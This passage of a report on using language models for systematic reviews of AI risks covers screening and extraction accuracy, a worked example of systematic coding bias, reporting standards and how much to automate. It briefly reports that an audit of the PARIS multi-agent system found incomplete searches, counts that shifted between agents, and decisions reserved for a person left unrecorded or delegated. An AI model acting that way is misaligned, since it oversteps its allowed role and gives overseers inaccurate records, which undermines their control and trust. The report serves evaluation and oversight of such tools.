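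| Screening against human reviewers | otto-SR, an automated workflow | Recall of 96.7%, compared with 81.7% for people |
| Extraction for systematic reviews | GPT-4 | About 80% accuracy overall |
| Extraction checked against two people | ChatGPT-4o | Good enough to act as a second extractor, but not the only one |
| Extraction of means and standard deviations from trials | Several models | Accuracy as low as 24–56% |

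GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so these error rates probably overstate how often current models fail. But newer models still need clear criteria. For example, any new screener, human or model, would have to guess how the MIT team separated "high-level frameworks" from discussions that were too abstract.

The extraction results also have little bearing on AI risk reviews, because the worst errors involved numbers in trial reports, and risk frameworks contain few numbers. The hard part for an AI risk reviewer is deciding whether a paragraph contains one risk or several, and none of these tests measured that.

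Newer systems attempt the whole review. PARIS, which is built on Anthropic's Claude Code, uses 15 specialized agents to go from the research question to a draft manuscript, and a person must approve the work at three points. Cruz and colleagues ran it on two topics and then audited the records. They found incomplete searches, counts that changed as one agent passed work to another, and some decisions reserved for a person that were either unrecorded or delegated. No one has yet compared the finished reviews with human ones.

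### Repeating an answer and getting it right

"Reproducible" can mean that a model gives the same answer each time, or that a different, competent coder would reach that answer too. A team can check whether the model repeats its answers by running it twice, but checking whether another coder would agree requires reference answers that do not come from the model.

For example, suppose the Repository's published causal codes are all correct, with AI as the cause in 622 of the 1,480 entries (42%) and humans in 562 (38%). Suppose also that a tired human coder gets 148 entries wrong, mistaking AI for humans as often as humans for AI. The mistakes cancel out, so the shares remain 42% and 38%.

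A model makes half as many mistakes, 74, but they are all the same: it codes AI as the cause whenever people's choice of training data leads to discrimination. This raises the share for AI to 47% and lowers the share for humans to 33%. The gap between them grows from 4 points to 14, even though the model is the more accurate coder.

Running the model again would produce the same 74 errors, so the two runs would agree perfectly. A second model might give different answers. *agent-risk* (2026) describes a review in which two models from different families independently coded 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance documents on AI agents. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and an independent person.

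A human check of a sample can reveal this kind of error if the checker records the direction of each error. In the example, 100 random entries would contain about five errors, all changing "human" to "AI". If errors were equally likely in both directions, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. With 200 entries and ten errors, that chance falls to 0.2%.

A team that finds a consistent error can correct it with little effort by adding a rule to the prompt and having the model code the database again. The prompt is also a written record of the rules. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for instance, includes instructions for a model to avoid codes as general as "AI risk" and to use a single code for opposing views of the same risk.

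Repeating the same answer years later is harder because companies change and withdraw the models they host. In *PRISMA-LLM*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) examined 888 papers published up to June 2025 on automating reviews. Of the uses where they could identify the language models, 84% relied only on proprietary or hosted models, and 5% only on models with downloadable weights. A team can archive a downloadable model, but can save only the prompts and outputs of a hosted one. Those records let others check the work, though not necessarily repeat it.

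### What reviewers have to record

Flemyng et al. (2025) set out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, four organizations that support or publish evidence reviews. Under this position, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise their methods, and they remain responsible for the result. They must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, but they generally need not report using it to correct spelling.

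ARISMA and PRISMA-LLM are more detailed but have less authority. Despite its name, PRISMA-LLM is not an official extension of PRISMA, and its developers have not yet tested it with users.

| | Joint statement | ARISMA | PRISMA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Position of four review organizations | Earlier research and consultations with 21 experts | Analysis of 888 papers, with earlier guidance |
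| Details of the tool | Name, version, date, purpose and reasons for using it | A protocol appendix that also covers prompts, input data and the plan for testing | Also settings, document processing and how outputs became decisions |
| Details of errors | Limitations, possible biases and steps taken to verify outputs | A running log of every important failure | Counts of errors and corrections, and of items processed by AI and by people |
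| Human role | Oversight and final responsibility | Approval of every consequential decision | A statement of who checked the outputs and what proportion they checked |

By these standards, the mitigation scan reported too little about its trial of language models, since it gave no model names or error counts. This omission matters less because the models' extractions did not go into the database. Jaworski and Sutton did much better by publishing their prompts, code, classified passages and human-checked labels, so readers can spot the puzzle over the harm label.

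ARISMA also requires retesting whenever the model, prompt or codebook changes. Adding the multi-agent risks subdomain to the Repository would have been such a change.

ARISMA divides extracted information into three classes. A model may fill in descriptive fields, such as a study's country, for a person to verify quickly. It may make suggestions for interpretive fields, such as a theme, but people must do the coding and settle differences. The third class is numbers that affect the synthesis, and people must check each one against its source. Most of what matters in a review of AI risks, including the risk category and its cause, is interpretive. A review team that follows ARISMA would therefore save less work than the model's speed at producing labels suggests.

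Cochrane's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* advises reviewers to "proceed with mitigations" when they use any tool based on a language model, either by checking its output or by testing it within their own review. Cochrane is still gathering evidence, and planned to compare AI tools with its usual methods in about 15 review updates. The trade news site Knowledgespeak reported that this work was due to finish in the second half of 2026, with the results to follow.

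### How much should reviewers automate?

One argument for wider automation is that people make mistakes too. Flemyng and co-authors cite an estimated 13% risk that a person screening abstracts alone will wrongly exclude a relevant study, and they suggest AI as a possible second screener. For the Repository, one author screened all 4,192 records from citations and experts, so a model could have been useful there.

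A model could also screen records that would otherwise go unread, such as the 9,343 that the MIT team didn't read. Suppose 19 of them are eligible, as in the earlier example, and a model screens as well as otto-SR, which correctly rejected 97.9% of irrelevant records according to Cruz and colleagues. It would find about 18 of the 19 and wrongly flag about 196 others. A person could read all the flagged abstracts in under two hours. The model might do much worse on AI risk than on medicine, but even with a recall of 60% it would find about 11 documents that the team missed.

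Language models may be useful in reviews but still not reliable enough to work without human checking. Zabaleta and Lin looked at 118 papers that gave only positive overall assessments of language models in reviews, and 52% of these still reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its task required. Off-the-shelf software had even less evidence behind it. Of the papers on such products since 2023, 38% reported no evaluation, compared with 9% of the papers on language models.

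Human checking can also become a formality, as the delegated decisions in PARIS show. A person who sees the model's answer first may accept any reasonable suggestion, especially after hundreds of correct ones. Reviewers can guard against this by coding a sample before they see the model's labels. They should also read some documents in full to look for omissions.

How much reviewers can rely on a model therefore depends on the task. They have little to lose by using one to suggest search terms or screen records that would otherwise go unread, because they can check what it adds. For coding, a model can reasonably assign the first labels if people independently check enough of them to detect a consistent error. The evidence does not yet support leaving extraction to a model alone, because the closest trial found omissions and nobody has published a comparable test with a current model.

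Such a test would take little extra work as part of the replication study proposed earlier, in which two outsiders extract risks from the same 15 documents. A model could be the third extractor, working from the same instructions. If its entries matched each person's about as often as the two people's entries matched each other, a team could justify using it as a second extractor. Some of the documents should be ones not already in the Repository, because the Repository's entries are public and a model may have learned them in training.
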